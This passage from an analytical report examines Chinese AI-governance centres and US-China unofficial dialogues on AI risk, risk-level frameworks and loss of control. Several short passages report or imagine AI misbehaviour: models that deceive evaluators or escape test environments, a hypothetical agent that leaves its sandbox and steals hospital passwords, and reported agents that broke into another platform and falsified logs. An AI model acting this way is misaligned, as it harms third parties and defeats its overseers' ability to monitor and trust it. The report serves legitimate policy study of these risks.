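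Chinese leaders' language on AI risk has also moved closer to the scientists'. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary mentioned "unprecedented risks" and systems for monitoring, warning and emergency response. Xi told the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that countries must keep improving their measures against loss of control. That September, official Chinese guidance listed dangers from models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. The guidance is not binding. The first two dangers were among the scientists' red lines of March 2024, but Chinese officials could also have learned of them from foreign AI companies, which had reported similar behaviour.

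In June 2025, Singer and colleagues wrote that the next month's conference in Shanghai would show how seriously China's leaders took AI safety and whether concrete commitments would follow. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the conference, and the companies renewed their promises without DeepSeek. In October, the three researchers concluded that CnAISDA had taken little substantive action against global risks.

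The objection therefore applies to the association but not to its members. They had influence before CnAISDA existed, since Xue was already chairing the committee that wrote the 2021 ethical norms. New official language is therefore weak evidence that the association itself has changed policy. The association has given its members a title that foreign governments recognise, which may strengthen their position in Beijing. The power to test Chinese models before release would be much stronger evidence that the association has a role at home. When I-AIIG described the association's future work in July 2026, it mentioned research, standards and international dialogue, but no such power.

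## 2024 to 2026: new centres for AI, international strategy and China-US relations

Fudan University opened the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, five months after CnAISDA launched in Paris. A university president directs the center and a city government sponsors it. Its best-known researchers study politics and data policy.

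CGAIG is the best documented of the centres that have taken up AI and international strategy since 2024. Other institutions also work on these subjects. ShanghaiTech University's think tank for education and sustainable development now analyses US-China summits. Tongji University, also in Shanghai, employs Lu Chuanying, who took part in the crisis exercises of the Brookings-CISS dialogue. In Beijing, the director of CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity writes about AI for foreign readers.

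### Why Shanghai sponsored a centre

Shanghai was already involved in AI diplomacy. The city government and several national ministries founded the World AI Conference in 2018, according to Sixth Tone. On 16 July 2026, the day before that year's conference, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, agreed to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier.

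The new organisation will have its headquarters in Shanghai. In a People's Daily interview from the same week (*Jin Li*, 2026), Jin Li, the president of Fudan and director of CGAIG, described this as recognition of the city's strengths. He wanted the centre to turn Shanghai's experience with AI in public services, hospitals and weather warnings into knowledge that other countries could use.

In its overview, CGAIG acknowledges "strong support" from the city government but gives no amount. Pan Yan, a deputy director of Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Information Technology, attended the centre's forum at the 2026 conference, according to CGAIG. Alibaba Cloud, a branch of the Chinese technology company, helped to organise the forum. It supplies AI services and may have to follow the rules discussed there, but helping with the forum does not make Alibaba a regular funder.

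Funding may be a concern. Jin told People's Daily that a university-led platform needs "more stable mechanisms for financial and institutional support" to succeed. He was talking about such platforms in general, but the interviewer had asked about bottlenecks at his own.

The city of Beijing oversees Zeng Yi's safety institute, while Shanghai sponsored a centre that works mainly on international rules and on training for developing countries. Competition between the two cities may have contributed to these different choices, since institutions in both had wanted to represent China on AI safety before CnAISDA existed.

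### Who runs CGAIG

Jin is a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. His executive director at CGAIG is Chen Zhimin, a vice president of the university, according to Fudan University's *Fudan Just Launched the Global AI Governance Hub* (2025). Their rank helps the centre receive UN officials and sign agreements abroad, but both also help run the university. The secretariat is at the Fudan Development Institute, a think tank within the university.

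The secretary-general is Yao Xu, an associate professor at that institute. Yao has worked in the technology department of the National Data Administration, an agency under the planning commission, and has held advisory and research posts connected with Shanghai's government and data industry, according to *Xu Yao*, a speaker profile from MCC, a Hungarian college. Yao's book is about how the European Union governs cross-border data. This background is unusual in a field full of former diplomats and specialists on America. It is also useful if, as Sheehan believes, the planning commission coordinates China's AI policy.

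Cai Cuihong, a deputy director, knows more about the United States. According to Asia Experts Forum's *AI and New Geopolitics*, Cai is a professor at Fudan's Center for American Studies and wrote *Cyberpolitics in U.S.-China Relations* and books on cyber governance in China and worldwide. Cai worked on cybersecurity before turning to AI. The two governments had already tried to agree on rules for cybersecurity and largely failed.

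Cai's writing on AI since the centre opened has supported Chinese policy. Cai (2025) argued in *全球人工智能治理* ("Global AI Governance") that China offers countries an institutional alternative to the Western approach. In Cai's account, the Chinese approach gives the right to development as much weight as security, and combines technological self-reliance with open cooperation and help for poorer countries.

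Below this level the staff is young. *全球人工智能治理趋势* ("Trends in Global AI Governance"; Yao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a report for the centre's July forum, lists 13 contributors. Eight are research assistants, two are project managers, and the other three, Yao, Jiang Tianjiao and Xin Yanyan, also have posts at the Fudan Development Institute. The list may leave out staff who did not work on the report, but it suggests that CGAIG relies on the older institute for its experienced researchers.

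### Partners in developing countries

The day after CGAIG's launch, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, and Armida Alisjahbana, who heads its commission for Asia and the Pacific, led separate delegations to Fudan University. The university called the visits its first high-level contact with the UN on AI governance.

A year later, on 5 July 2026, the centre helped launch a UN-supported network at the headquarters of the World Trade Organization in Geneva. Its members teach governments and researchers in poorer countries to use and regulate AI. The network has nearly 30 members in 19 countries, according to CGAIG's *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* (2026). CGAIG represented China in the preparations, which took almost two years, so Fudan must have inherited work that others had begun. The centre led the planning for an interim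 secretariat and the drafting of the network's rules. Institutions from countries such as Brazil, India, Senegal, Saudi Arabia and Germany signed at the launch, but CGAIG's list of signatories includes no American institution.

Drafting a network's rules gives modest but lasting power over who may join, which projects receive attention and what members offer one another. China has argued for years that the UN should lead in governing AI, and the centre gives it a way to act on that argument at a non-governmental level.

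When People's Daily asked Jin about his centre's main achievements in its first year, he named this network, software that helps to review the ethics of AI research, and a fellowship for visiting scholars from countries including Spain, Ecuador and India. He did not mention the United States, though he warned that a few technologically advanced countries should not turn their own rules into barriers for everyone else.

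CGAIG lists four fields of research: international rules, the technology behind governance, help for countries with less capacity, and "agenda-setting and international communication". Relations with the United States are not among them. The fourth field makes presenting China's views abroad part of the centre's research.

### What CGAIG writes about the United States

The centre has nevertheless written at length about US-China talks. Yao, Xin and two research assistants wrote CGAIG's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) before Presidents Trump and Xi met in May. The centre posted it in English on 17 May, two days after Trump left, but the text still described the visit as upcoming. Jensen Huang, the head of the American chipmaker Nvidia, had joined Trump's flight in Alaska on 13 May, but the paper says he was absent from the delegation and treats this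 as a sign that chip exports would remain a difficult subject.

A Chinese official would probably find the paper's guide to American opinion the most useful part. It divides American strategists into three camps:

- Hawks think that China uses dialogue to gain time and narrow the technological gap, so any talks should go together with maximum pressure.
- Moderates think that the two countries can cooperate without trusting each other, because neither wants terrorists or criminals to misuse AI.
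- Structural realists think that both countries are using a calm period to strengthen themselves, and that the calm does not mean relations have improved.

This is a fair summary of the camps, and it names real people and institutions in the first one, such as the Council on Foreign Relations and Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official.

The paper is less even-handed about obstacles. The political ones it lists include America's divided politics, its hard line on China and disagreements between its agencies, but none within China, such as the overlapping claims of Chinese ministries.

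A second paper, CGAIG's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), followed on 25 May and dealt first with chips. Washington had reportedly allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. But American rules from January required Nvidia to give the US government part of the revenue and to send the chips through the United States for testing, which made Beijing worry about tampering. Nvidia had not yet delivered any of these chips. The centre noted that Chinese manufacturers supplied more than 41 percent of the AI accelerator chips shipped in the domestic market in 2025. It concluded that China was unlikely to accept "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair access.

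CGAIG called chips the most practical and easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in talks on AI. A delivery of chips is easier to check than a promise to develop AI responsibly. But the test favours Beijing, because it judges sincerity mainly by what Washington allows China to buy, and the United States had refused to negotiate over export controls in 2024. Xue Lan's "safe zones" would instead set such disputes aside. An American negotiator who had heard only Xue would underestimate how much chips matter to other Chinese experts.

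CGAIG also read a lot into a remark by Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who called the two countries "AI superpowers". It took this as the first public American acknowledgement that China was an equal. Yet the same paper quotes Bessent as saying that the Chinese were "substantially behind us" and that Washington could discuss AI with them because it was in the lead. The paper is better on data. It cites Stanford University's finding that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent on a popular ranking in March 2026, but adds that private investment in AI is about 23 times larger in the United States and that this gap is growing.

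### ShanghaiTech's Strategy Notes

ShanghaiTech's think tank is the Center for Education, Innovation, and Sustainable Development (CEISD). CEISD says the university set it up to study how AI affects science, the economy and society, and to find policies for sustainable development and global governance. US-China relations are not part of its name or stated purpose.

The centre was still hiring in December 2025. Shanghai Municipal Government's *ShanghaiTech University recruiting global research talent* (2025) lists 14 openings, including five for visiting researchers and two for engineers to work on data and AI applications. By May 2026 the centre had published the ninth issue of its "Strategy Note" series.

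That issue, CEISD's *中美元首会晤后大国博弈进入“建设性战略稳定”新阶段* (2026), is an unsigned analysis in Chinese of the Trump-Xi summit. Its title includes the summit's label for relations between the two countries, "constructive strategic stability". The note covers trade, Taiwan, the war in Iran, AI and climate policy. It draws heavily on foreign news reports and also mentions the price of silver and the clothes that Elon Musk's six-year-old son wore in the Great Hall of the People.

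The chapter on AI is gloomier than anything CGAIG wrote about the summit. It warns that models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can find security flaws that human experts had missed for decades. It also cites research by CSIS, a Washington think tank, and the American company Scale AI that found models tended to escalate when tested on foreign policy crises. The summit produced no joint technical group and no binding agreement on military AI. The note says this is because the governments lack basic trust and neither wants to slow down.

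CEISD also wrote that at the Geneva talks of May 2024, the American technical experts wanted to discuss catastrophic risks, while the Chinese policy experts treated the subject as leverage for getting controls on advanced chips lifted. No Chinese official has publicly described the meeting this way. Seth Center, who helped lead the American delegation, gives much the same account as CEISD.

### CICIR's technology researchers

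CICIR is far older than these university centres. It works on technology, and its researchers join unofficial talks. Li Yan directs its Institute of Sci-Tech and Cyber Security Studies. Liu Chong, a member of the Chinese team in the Brookings dialogue, also headed an institute at CICIR as of 2024.

In December 2025 Li wrote in China-US Focus that the Manhattan Project was a poor model for AI. The project had concentrated resources on a single breakthrough under particular historical conditions, and Li thought competition in AI worked differently. The argument suits Beijing, which would rather not face an American crash programme, but it also counts against a Chinese one.

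CICIR, an intelligence ministry's think tank, works closely with universities. In November 2024 it was one of 15 institutions that launched the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance* (2024). Participants also included Fudan, Tongji, a university that trains police, and CAICT, the testing institute that later joined CnAISDA. Foreign readers who cite the report are therefore citing researchers from both CICIR and civilian universities.

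People also move from CICIR to universities. Da Wei, now director of CISS, headed CICIR's Institute of American Studies from 2013 to 2017, then became assistant president of the University of International Relations, and joined Tsinghua in January 2021, according to Jiang's *What Strategic Stability Means for China-U.S. Relations*.

The table compares the newer institutions with Tsinghua's two centres and CICIR's technology institute.

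| | CISS | I-AIIG | CGAIG | CEISD | CICIR's technology institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Tsinghua University | Tsinghua University | Fudan University | ShanghaiTech University | CICIR |
| Founded | November 2018 | Approved April 2020 | July 2025 | Not established; hiring by December 2025 | Not established |
| Head and earlier career | Da Wei, CICIR researcher | Xue Lan, science policy scholar | Jin Li, scientist and president of Fudan | Not established | Li Yan, previously its executive director |
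| Supervising body | Tsinghua | Tsinghua | Fudan | ShanghaiTech | CICIR, which has ties to the Ministry of State Security |
| Known funding | Donations; two foundations paid for the Brookings talks | UN Development Programme support for some activities | Shanghai city government; amount not public | Not established | Not established |
| American partners | Brookings and others | No regular dialogue partner identified; an American scientist sits on its academic committee | None identified | None identified | None of its own identified; CICIR staff join the CISS team |
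| Main output | Track-two talks, seminars and surveys | UN forums, research and training | Policy papers, a training network and fellowships | Strategy Notes | Research and commentary on technology and security |

Tsinghua and the newer centres differ most in their links with American partners. Tsinghua has a long-running dialogue with an American institution, while the newer centres mainly write about the United States. They can still influence what Chinese officials believe about Washington, but they have had less chance to test their ideas on Americans.

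### Three people, six institutions

There are fewer separate voices in this field than centres, because one expert can be affiliated with several. For example, *建构人工智能发展的国际规则* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2023), a paper on international rules for AI, lists Lu Chuanying with two posts at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a foreign policy think tank, and as an expert at CISS. By 2026 he had moved to Tongji University, where he is a professor and vice dean of the School of Political Science and International Relations. He is also vice president of the Shanghai Association for Artificial Intelligence and Social Development.

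He continued to work for CISS, writing one of the five chapters in its study of AI in China and the US, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). His chapter compares the two countries' different paths to AGI. He was also a guest on the CISS podcast episode *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), which listed his Tongji and association titles but not his connection with CISS.

Xiao Qian, a deputy head of both CISS and I-AIIG, hosted that episode, and Yao Xu of CGAIG and the Fudan Development Institute was another guest. An American official who asked Tongji, the Shanghai association, CISS, I-AIIG, CGAIG and the Fudan Development Institute for one expert opinion each on the new government dialogue could have received all six from these three people, who had just discussed the question together. CGAIG put the CISS episode on its own website the same day, so the official might also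 have counted the conversation twice.

The third guest, Fu Hongyu, directs a centre on AI governance at Alibaba's research institute, which also employs one of CISS's non-resident fellows. Cai is a professor at Fudan's Center for American Studies, whose deputy director, Zhao Minghao, is an expert for the CISS China Forum.

Americans could easily mistake agreement among these institutions for a broad consensus. If Tongji, CISS and the Shanghai association all supported a proposal, their support might reflect the view of a single scholar. The contacts are also fragile because they depend on so few people. If the authorities refused Lu permission to travel, three institutions would lose the same representative.

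A small group also has advantages. Its members can quickly pass on what they hear, and new participants don't have to learn the vocabulary from scratch. People at the same institution sometimes disagree, as when Lu and Xiao gave different answers about AGI, so counting people and recording what each has argued is more informative than counting centres.

### Can the centres be independent?

Critics can reasonably say that none of these centres is independent, and that meeting their staff is little different from meeting the Chinese government. The Party supervises the universities. Shanghai's government sponsors CGAIG, and People's Daily introduced its interview with Jin by asking how Fudan was contributing to global AI governance "on behalf of China". Scholars need permission to travel. Those who want influence at home must write reports that officials find useful, and they know that other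 officials will read what they say abroad.

CICIR is the hardest case because it has ties to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. An American who explains to a CICIR researcher how the Pentagon tests its AI may be giving information to an intelligence service, even if the researcher is sincere and the meeting is useful. The American may also hear a version of Chinese policy that the ministry wants Washington to believe. No participant can rule out either possibility. Inviting more academics, the usual remedy, does little when a university's scholars have worked at CICIR or write with its staff.

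Defenders of the talks reply that these people are worth meeting because they are close to the state. A fully independent Chinese scholar might speak more freely but would have no way of knowing what the Foreign Ministry could accept, and perhaps no one there would read the scholar's report. The Americans use former officials for the same reason. Kahl's Chinese counterparts presumably valued his Pentagon experience more than they would have valued a professor's independence.

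Both arguments are sound, but they concern different uses of the talks. If Americans want to know what Beijing might sign, they need someone to relay its position, and someone from CICIR may be the best source. If they want to pass an idea to Chinese leaders, they need someone those leaders trust. But if they want to know whether Chinese experts really believe that people could lose control of AI, closeness to the state is a drawback, because an expert following instructions may say the same things as one who is worried.

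Seth Center said in a September 2026 interview (WVIA, *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*, 2026) that Chinese officials in Geneva had been courteous but had "decided to play for geopolitical advantage" and chosen not to take the risks seriously. He thought that a body of researchers in China had since come to take them more seriously, and that the leadership had begun to speak about safety a little more openly.

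Center's view only partly supports the defenders. If researchers are more worried than officials, Americans who meet only researchers will expect too much from the Chinese government. Center suggested that Beijing might see American companies' warnings about their own systems as an opportunity to sell Chinese models around the world while the United States struggles with the problem. A Chinese researcher could privately regret such a policy but have no power to change it.

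### Relayed positions and personal views

On 19 May 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China and the United States, as two major AI powers, should work together to develop and govern the technology. CEISD quoted the remark and named Guo, and CGAIG attributed it to the ministry. A month later, Xiao and colleagues repeated Guo's Chinese sentence character for character in the introduction to their study, without mentioning the ministry.

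The study's introduction is unsigned, but each of its five chapters has a named author, so readers can reasonably treat the introduction as the official position and look for the scholars' views in the chapters. Xiao's chapter, for example, begins with a complaint that discussion of the summit had concentrated on tariffs, trade and semiconductors.

*The Great Changes in the World* (2026), by CICIR's Institute of American Studies, is dated 13 May, the day Trump arrived in Beijing. In Sinocism's English translation, the institute wrote that the world needed a "strategic, constructive, and stable" relationship between China and the United States. At the summit, China then proposed "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The researchers may have seen the phrase in advance, helped to devise it, or simply used familiar terms, since Washington and Beijing had spoken of a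 "constructive strategic partnership" as early as 1997.

It matters to anyone who meets CICIR staff whether its researchers only saw the phrase early, which would show good access to officials, or helped to write it, which would show influence over them. The report's date is stronger evidence of access than of influence. Once the leaders had adopted the phrase, its appearance in other institutions' papers revealed very little. CEISD's explanation was that Chinese officials do not issue such a formula lightly, and that once the other side accepts it, Beijing can accuse Washington of breaking it.

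A statement that is awkward for Beijing is better evidence of a personal view. The clearest example is CEISD's account of Geneva, which says that the Chinese side used talks about safety to seek relief from chip controls. Grünberg and Stec warn that candour can be arranged, but that is less likely here because CEISD wrote in Chinese. However, the note relies so much on foreign reports that its unnamed writers may have repeated an American version of events without weighing it. It shows that a Chinese university could publish the criticism, but not that anyone there had reached it independently.

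Disagreement between colleagues also suggests that they are thinking independently. Lu and Xiao probably would not have answered the question about AGI differently if both had been following the same instructions. Agreement with the government is harder to interpret, because scholars can have good reasons for it. Nearly every expert in either country supports human control over nuclear weapons, so a Chinese scholar who supports it may have reached that view independently or received it from an office in Beijing.

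In such cases an American can ask the scholar to apply the principle to a situation for which no ministry has written an answer, such as an AI warning system reporting an attack when the human analysts disagree. A scholar with a worked-out view can say what a commander should do, while one who is relaying a position will probably repeat the principle or ask for time. Schneider's exercises put Chinese and American participants in situations like this.

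## 2025 to mid-2026: unofficial talks on loss of control, risk levels and digital trade

When the Brookings and CISS teams met in Munich in February 2025, they spent only the last of three sessions on another exercise, this time about AI in command and decision-making systems. In the first two, they discussed the vocabulary of AI risk and how to sort risks into levels, according to CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025). They discussed both subjects again at the next two rounds.

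| Round | Date and place | Attendance | Leaders named | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 13–14 February 2025, Munich | Nearly 40 | Fu Ying; Cecilia Rouse, president of Brookings | Risk terms, risk levels, AI in command systems |
| 13 | 15–16 November 2025, Dubai | More than 30 | Da Wei; Colin Kahl | Risk levels, loss of control, AI and nuclear weapons |
| 14 | 11–12 February 2026, Munich | More than 40 | None | Loss of control, risk levels, misuse by non-state actors, nuclear and biological security |

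At the twelfth round, Xiao Qian chaired the session on vocabulary with Tucker Hamilton, who used to run AI testing for the US Air Force. The experts exchanged about 20 terms, and each side wrote its own definitions of nine, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Anthropic's Michael Sellitto chaired the session on risk levels. He knew the technology well, but his company had an interest in how strictly governments classify its models.

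In Dubai the experts applied a framework of risk levels to particular cases. According to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025), they also ran two exercises, one on threats from non-state actors and the other on AI systems that behave inconsistently. At the fourteenth round they also discussed ways to align AI with human intentions.

Neither host appears to have announced a fifteenth round since, but the two teams met in Geneva on 17 June 2026 for what CISS called an intersessional meeting.

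Members have also presented the dialogue to officials. On 25 September 2025, Xiao and R. David Edelman described its progress at a round table in New York, at the invitation of the Minderoo Foundation. CISS (2025) reported that government representatives from the United States, Britain, Kenya and Denmark attended, but it did not name the Americans.

### Why the agenda moved away from weapons

The change had begun by October 2024, when the Venice round opened with a session on the risks of advanced AI, according to CISS (2024). The hosts have not explained the shift in their public accounts, but advances in AI are an obvious reason. When the dialogue began in 2019, the experts were worried about weapons that might choose their own targets. By 2025, AI agents could write software and operate computers, so a dangerous accident could begin in a company's test laboratory.

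Progress on military questions had also become harder. The presidents had already endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons in Lima. A more detailed agreement would probably require each country to reveal something about its command systems, and Sun Chenghao expects little such openness in the near term.

Misuse by non-state actors is easier to discuss because neither government has to accuse the other. A terrorist group that used AI to make a pathogen would threaten both countries. Edelman told Brookings that Chinese participants had raised this combination of AI and biology as a real concern.

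Other Americans noticed a change in Chinese attitudes. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University, joined several unofficial AI talks in Beijing and Shanghai in the summer of 2026 and found a sense of "shared vulnerability". Jack Shanahan said Chinese participants now admitted they were behind in some areas but thought AI was too important not to discuss. Both spoke to NPR for KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026).

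The new agenda is closer to Washington's priorities than to Beijing's. The same report described the United States as concerned about cyberattacks and loss of control, and China as more concerned about the stability of its political system and making its own hardware. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) reports that three American researchers travelled to China two weeks before the May 2026 Trump-Xi summit to make "the American case" on loss of control.

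Some Chinese writers are suspicious of this emphasis. A CISS commentary argues that when Americans stress existential risks from the most advanced models, they present their own companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. That may be true, but the companies could still be right about the danger.

The agenda also has a gap, because experts who concentrate on terrorists and faulty machines can avoid discussing how the two governments might deliberately use AI against each other.

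### How a framework of risk levels works

A framework of risk levels helps its users decide how to respond to an event or an AI system. They assign it a level based on how much harm could result, how likely that harm is and whether people can still intervene. Each level requires certain measures, such as more tests before release or a warning to another government. Two countries can keep different laws and still use a common framework if they would assign the same event roughly the same level.

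Asking experts to classify the same hypothetical incident can reveal that they mean different things by "serious", even if they all agree that a serious incident deserves a warning. The organiser can then change one fact, such as who owns the system or whether anyone was hurt, and see whether their answers change. Discussing the response also shows whether a government could carry out that response in time.

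CISS and Brookings have not said publicly how many risk levels their experts considered or how the levels differ. But Li Qiang, a military law specialist on the CISS team, wrote a Chinese paper on loss of control six weeks after the Dubai round. The paper shows how Li approaches the problem.

In CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), Li says loss of control occurs if a system "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives" or if people cannot effectively oversee its operation and intervene. Taken literally, the first condition covers even a chatbot that gets a simple sum wrong, which hardly anyone would call loss of control.

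Li also lists the risk that terrorists could learn from a model how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, which many Americans would classify as misuse. Li takes this example from China's official guidance, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which describes it as losing control over knowledge and capabilities. Two experts could therefore agree to put "loss of control" at the top of a scale while thinking of different events.

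### An illustration: an AI agent in a hospital network

The following case is an illustration, and there is no public record of the two teams discussing it. An American company is testing whether an AI agent can find security flaws in a closed copy of a computer network. Without being told to, the agent gets onto the internet, enters the network of a hospital in Shanghai and copies staff passwords. The company notices after six hours and shuts the agent down. The hospital keeps working throughout.

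Suppose the two countries share a scale with four levels:

- At level 1, the developer repairs the fault.
- At level 2, the developer also reports it to its own government.
- At level 3, that government warns the other one.
- At level 4, the two countries' leaders get involved.

American experts might disagree about this case. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard, the case belongs at level 2. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks unauthorised access by an agent is itself a likely reason to notify the other country, which would put the case at level 3. Both gave their views in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

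A Chinese expert who used Li's definition could choose level 3 or 4. The agent met the first condition as soon as it left the test network, because nobody intended it to do that, even though the company could still stop it. An American who reserves "loss of control" for systems that nobody can stop would call the same event a malfunction and might choose a lower level.

One expert would be judging how far the agent departed from its instructions, and the other would be judging the damage or the company's ability to intervene. Their nationalities would not necessarily determine who held which view. Framework 2.0 also describes a future AI that copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for power. A Chinese expert who thought of loss of control that way might consider the hospital case fairly minor.

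The answer could change again if the agent belonged to a contractor working for the Pentagon. Li suggests adapting two tests that international lawyers use when a state supports an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it finances, trains or equips the group and also helps organise or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered the act.

If the Pentagon had paid for the agent and planned its operations, a Chinese lawyer could use the first test to argue that the United States controlled it and was responsible for the break-in. An American lawyer could reply that nobody had ordered the break-in, so the second test was not met. Li does not choose between the tests. Neither test depends on whether anyone could have switched the agent off, so a state could have "overall control" of an agent it could not stop.

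The organisers could also swap the countries and have a Chinese agent enter an American hospital. If the experts then chose different risk levels, their answers would depend on whom they distrusted as well as on the risk. Schneider's exercises avoided this problem by not naming the countries, but a real government would know, or think it knew, whose agent it was.

In the first few hours, the hospital might know only that the intrusion came from the United States. Xiao (2026) warns in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that governments may have too little time and information to tell a technical failure from an attack. Similar accidents have already happened. VOA described agents built with OpenAI's models that broke into another company's platform during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity.

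### The CISS report of June 2026

CISS's study of AI in China and the United States is dated June 2026, but the centre did not post it on its research page until 18 August. The five contributors drew on the dialogue with Brookings. Xiao and Sun wrote mainly about what the two governments should do, while the other three each wrote on a narrower subject.

On the last page, CISS says that it carries out research commissioned by the Foreign Ministry, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Finance Ministry. It gives no amounts or project titles, and the projects may have nothing to do with the talks. Still, the centre has working relations with two ministries that matter for AI diplomacy and with a third whose vice minister reportedly helped to set up the government dialogue.

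Lu Chuanying's chapter compares US and Chinese approaches to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Lu argues that the usual debate over whether larger models will be enough or researchers need a new understanding of intelligence gives too little weight to the state's role. Because nobody knows which method will work, when it might succeed or how it would affect society, Lu thinks relying on markets alone may lock in one method too early and leave the public with the risks.

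Lu describes the United States as following a "model-centric path". A few large companies try to build ever more capable models, and the government supports them with research money, data centres and export controls. This can produce quick breakthroughs, but changing course is hard if the method stops working. China follows a "general-purpose infrastructure path", in which the state connects computing centres, opens up data and spreads AI through factories and public services. Lu considers this more stable but admits that coordination is expensive and that nobody can predict when breakthroughs will come.

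The contrast is useful but oversimplified. Lu acknowledges that China's strategy documents do not use the term AGI, so describing these policies as a path towards it is an interpretation. Xiao notes that leaders of Chinese companies, including Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, have discussed the goal of AGI in public. If Lu is broadly right, however, Americans may look for danger mainly in the most capable model, while Chinese officials look for it in systems that millions of people already use. The two sides would then want different facts when deciding a risk level.

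Qi Haotian of Peking University examines military AI at three levels. On the battlefield, AI speeds up targeting and supply, usually with limited effects. When commanders use it to coordinate whole regions and several services, an error can spread further and leave people less time to stop an escalation. At the strategic level, better detection could make a country fear that an enemy could find and destroy its nuclear forces. In a crisis, that country might feel it had to use its weapons before losing them.

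Qi points out that human control over the launch decision does not remove this danger, because the governments have to manage a whole system of people and machines. This point is stronger than the general praise for human control in most Chinese and American statements.

The chapter follows official policy in places, for example by recommending that nuclear powers promise not to use their weapons first. But Qi writes that both countries want to use AI to change the military balance in their own favour. Beijing says it does not seek an AI arms race, so this awkward statement probably reflects Qi's own view. Qi is less convincing about track-two talks, claiming that they have had "tangible policy impact" without giving an example. The chapter also dates the Lima statement a month late.

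Qi's most practical idea is a short form for AI incidents. The two sides would quickly exchange the time of the event, the sector affected, how sure they are about who caused it, any signs of deception and what they have done to contain it. They would leave the question of blame for later. In the hospital case, the form could reassure Beijing within hours, but only if the company had promptly told Washington. Triolo likewise thinks an incident channel would first require both countries to make their companies report serious incidents.

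Dong Ting, a CISS fellow, writes about disinformation, which according to the chapter has "barely entered the conversation" between the two countries except as an accusation. That is a slight exaggeration, since the Brookings and CISS teams discussed it in Venice in 2024. Dong is mainly concerned about speed, because a fake video can cause public anger and diplomatic protests within hours, while experts may need days or weeks to establish whether it is genuine. When two governments distrust each other, each may assume the other made it.

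Dong compares the problem to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when one important message from Khrushchev took almost 12 hours to reach Kennedy and be decoded. The two governments set up a hotline the following year. It settled none of their disputes, but Dong credits it with giving leaders time to think during later wars. The chapter proposes three steps:

- During a major incident, the two governments would consult for a few hours before responding politically.
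- Labels that show where an image or video came from would work in both countries.
- Each country would publish more official records in a form that AI systems can read.

By Dong's own estimate, the first step would not give forensic experts enough time, but a government could at least deny involvement and ask the other to wait. Labels would help with content from companies that use them, but a forger could choose a tool that doesn't add them. The last step addresses the less familiar danger that propagandists may write for AI systems that people later consult. This step could improve the systems' answers, but it would also give both governments another way to promote their own version of events.

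### What Edelman and Xiao said about obstacles

Edelman and Xiao appeared together in June 2026 at a United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research conference on AI, security and ethics in Geneva. Edelman told Hass afterwards that the dialogue rested on mutual interest, because the two governments did not trust each other. Edelman thought the main obstacle was the wider political relationship, which affected the experts even when they wanted to talk about something else. Edelman was encouraged that people in Beijing now said technology was moving faster than their government could follow, a complaint long familiar in Washington.

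CISS's account of Xiao's speech covers the project's findings and practical experience but mentions no obstacles. In her article that September, however, Xiao wrote that the main difficulties were political and that Chinese and American researchers had fewer and fewer chances to meet. She said they needed to be able to disagree without fearing that a meeting would harm their employers or make it harder for them to travel. She did not say which government she meant, but both China's travel controls and American restrictions on Chinese institutions fit her description.

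Xiao also described an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities understand the most advanced AI best but only governments can make policy or manage a national crisis. The Geneva trip showed one way the Chinese side tries to bridge this gap. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, met the CISS delegation and explained the official position on international AI discussions. The briefing would have helped the scholars represent that position accurately, but may also have made them less willing to depart from it.

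Unofficial talks also depend on the interest of American officials. Some participants told NPR that the Trump administration was less engaged with track-two talks than earlier administrations had been. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which runs its own talks with Chinese experts, said such meetings could gain time and prepare for official contacts but could not replace leadership.

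Unofficial talks can directly affect official negotiations when officials take an interest. Sarah Beran was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council after Beijing cut military contacts in 2022. She told NPR that her side floated ideas for resuming them in track-two talks, then negotiated through formal channels. Biden and Xi restored the contacts at Woodside in 2023. Her account is unusually good evidence because she was in government at the time, but it concerns military communication in general rather than AI specifically.

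Shanahan made a similar claim about AI, telling NPR that the Lima statement on nuclear weapons was possible only because of years of quiet dialogue. He took part in such talks but had left government long before the statement, so his account is weaker evidence than Beran's of what influenced the officials.

### A dialogue that publishes recommendations

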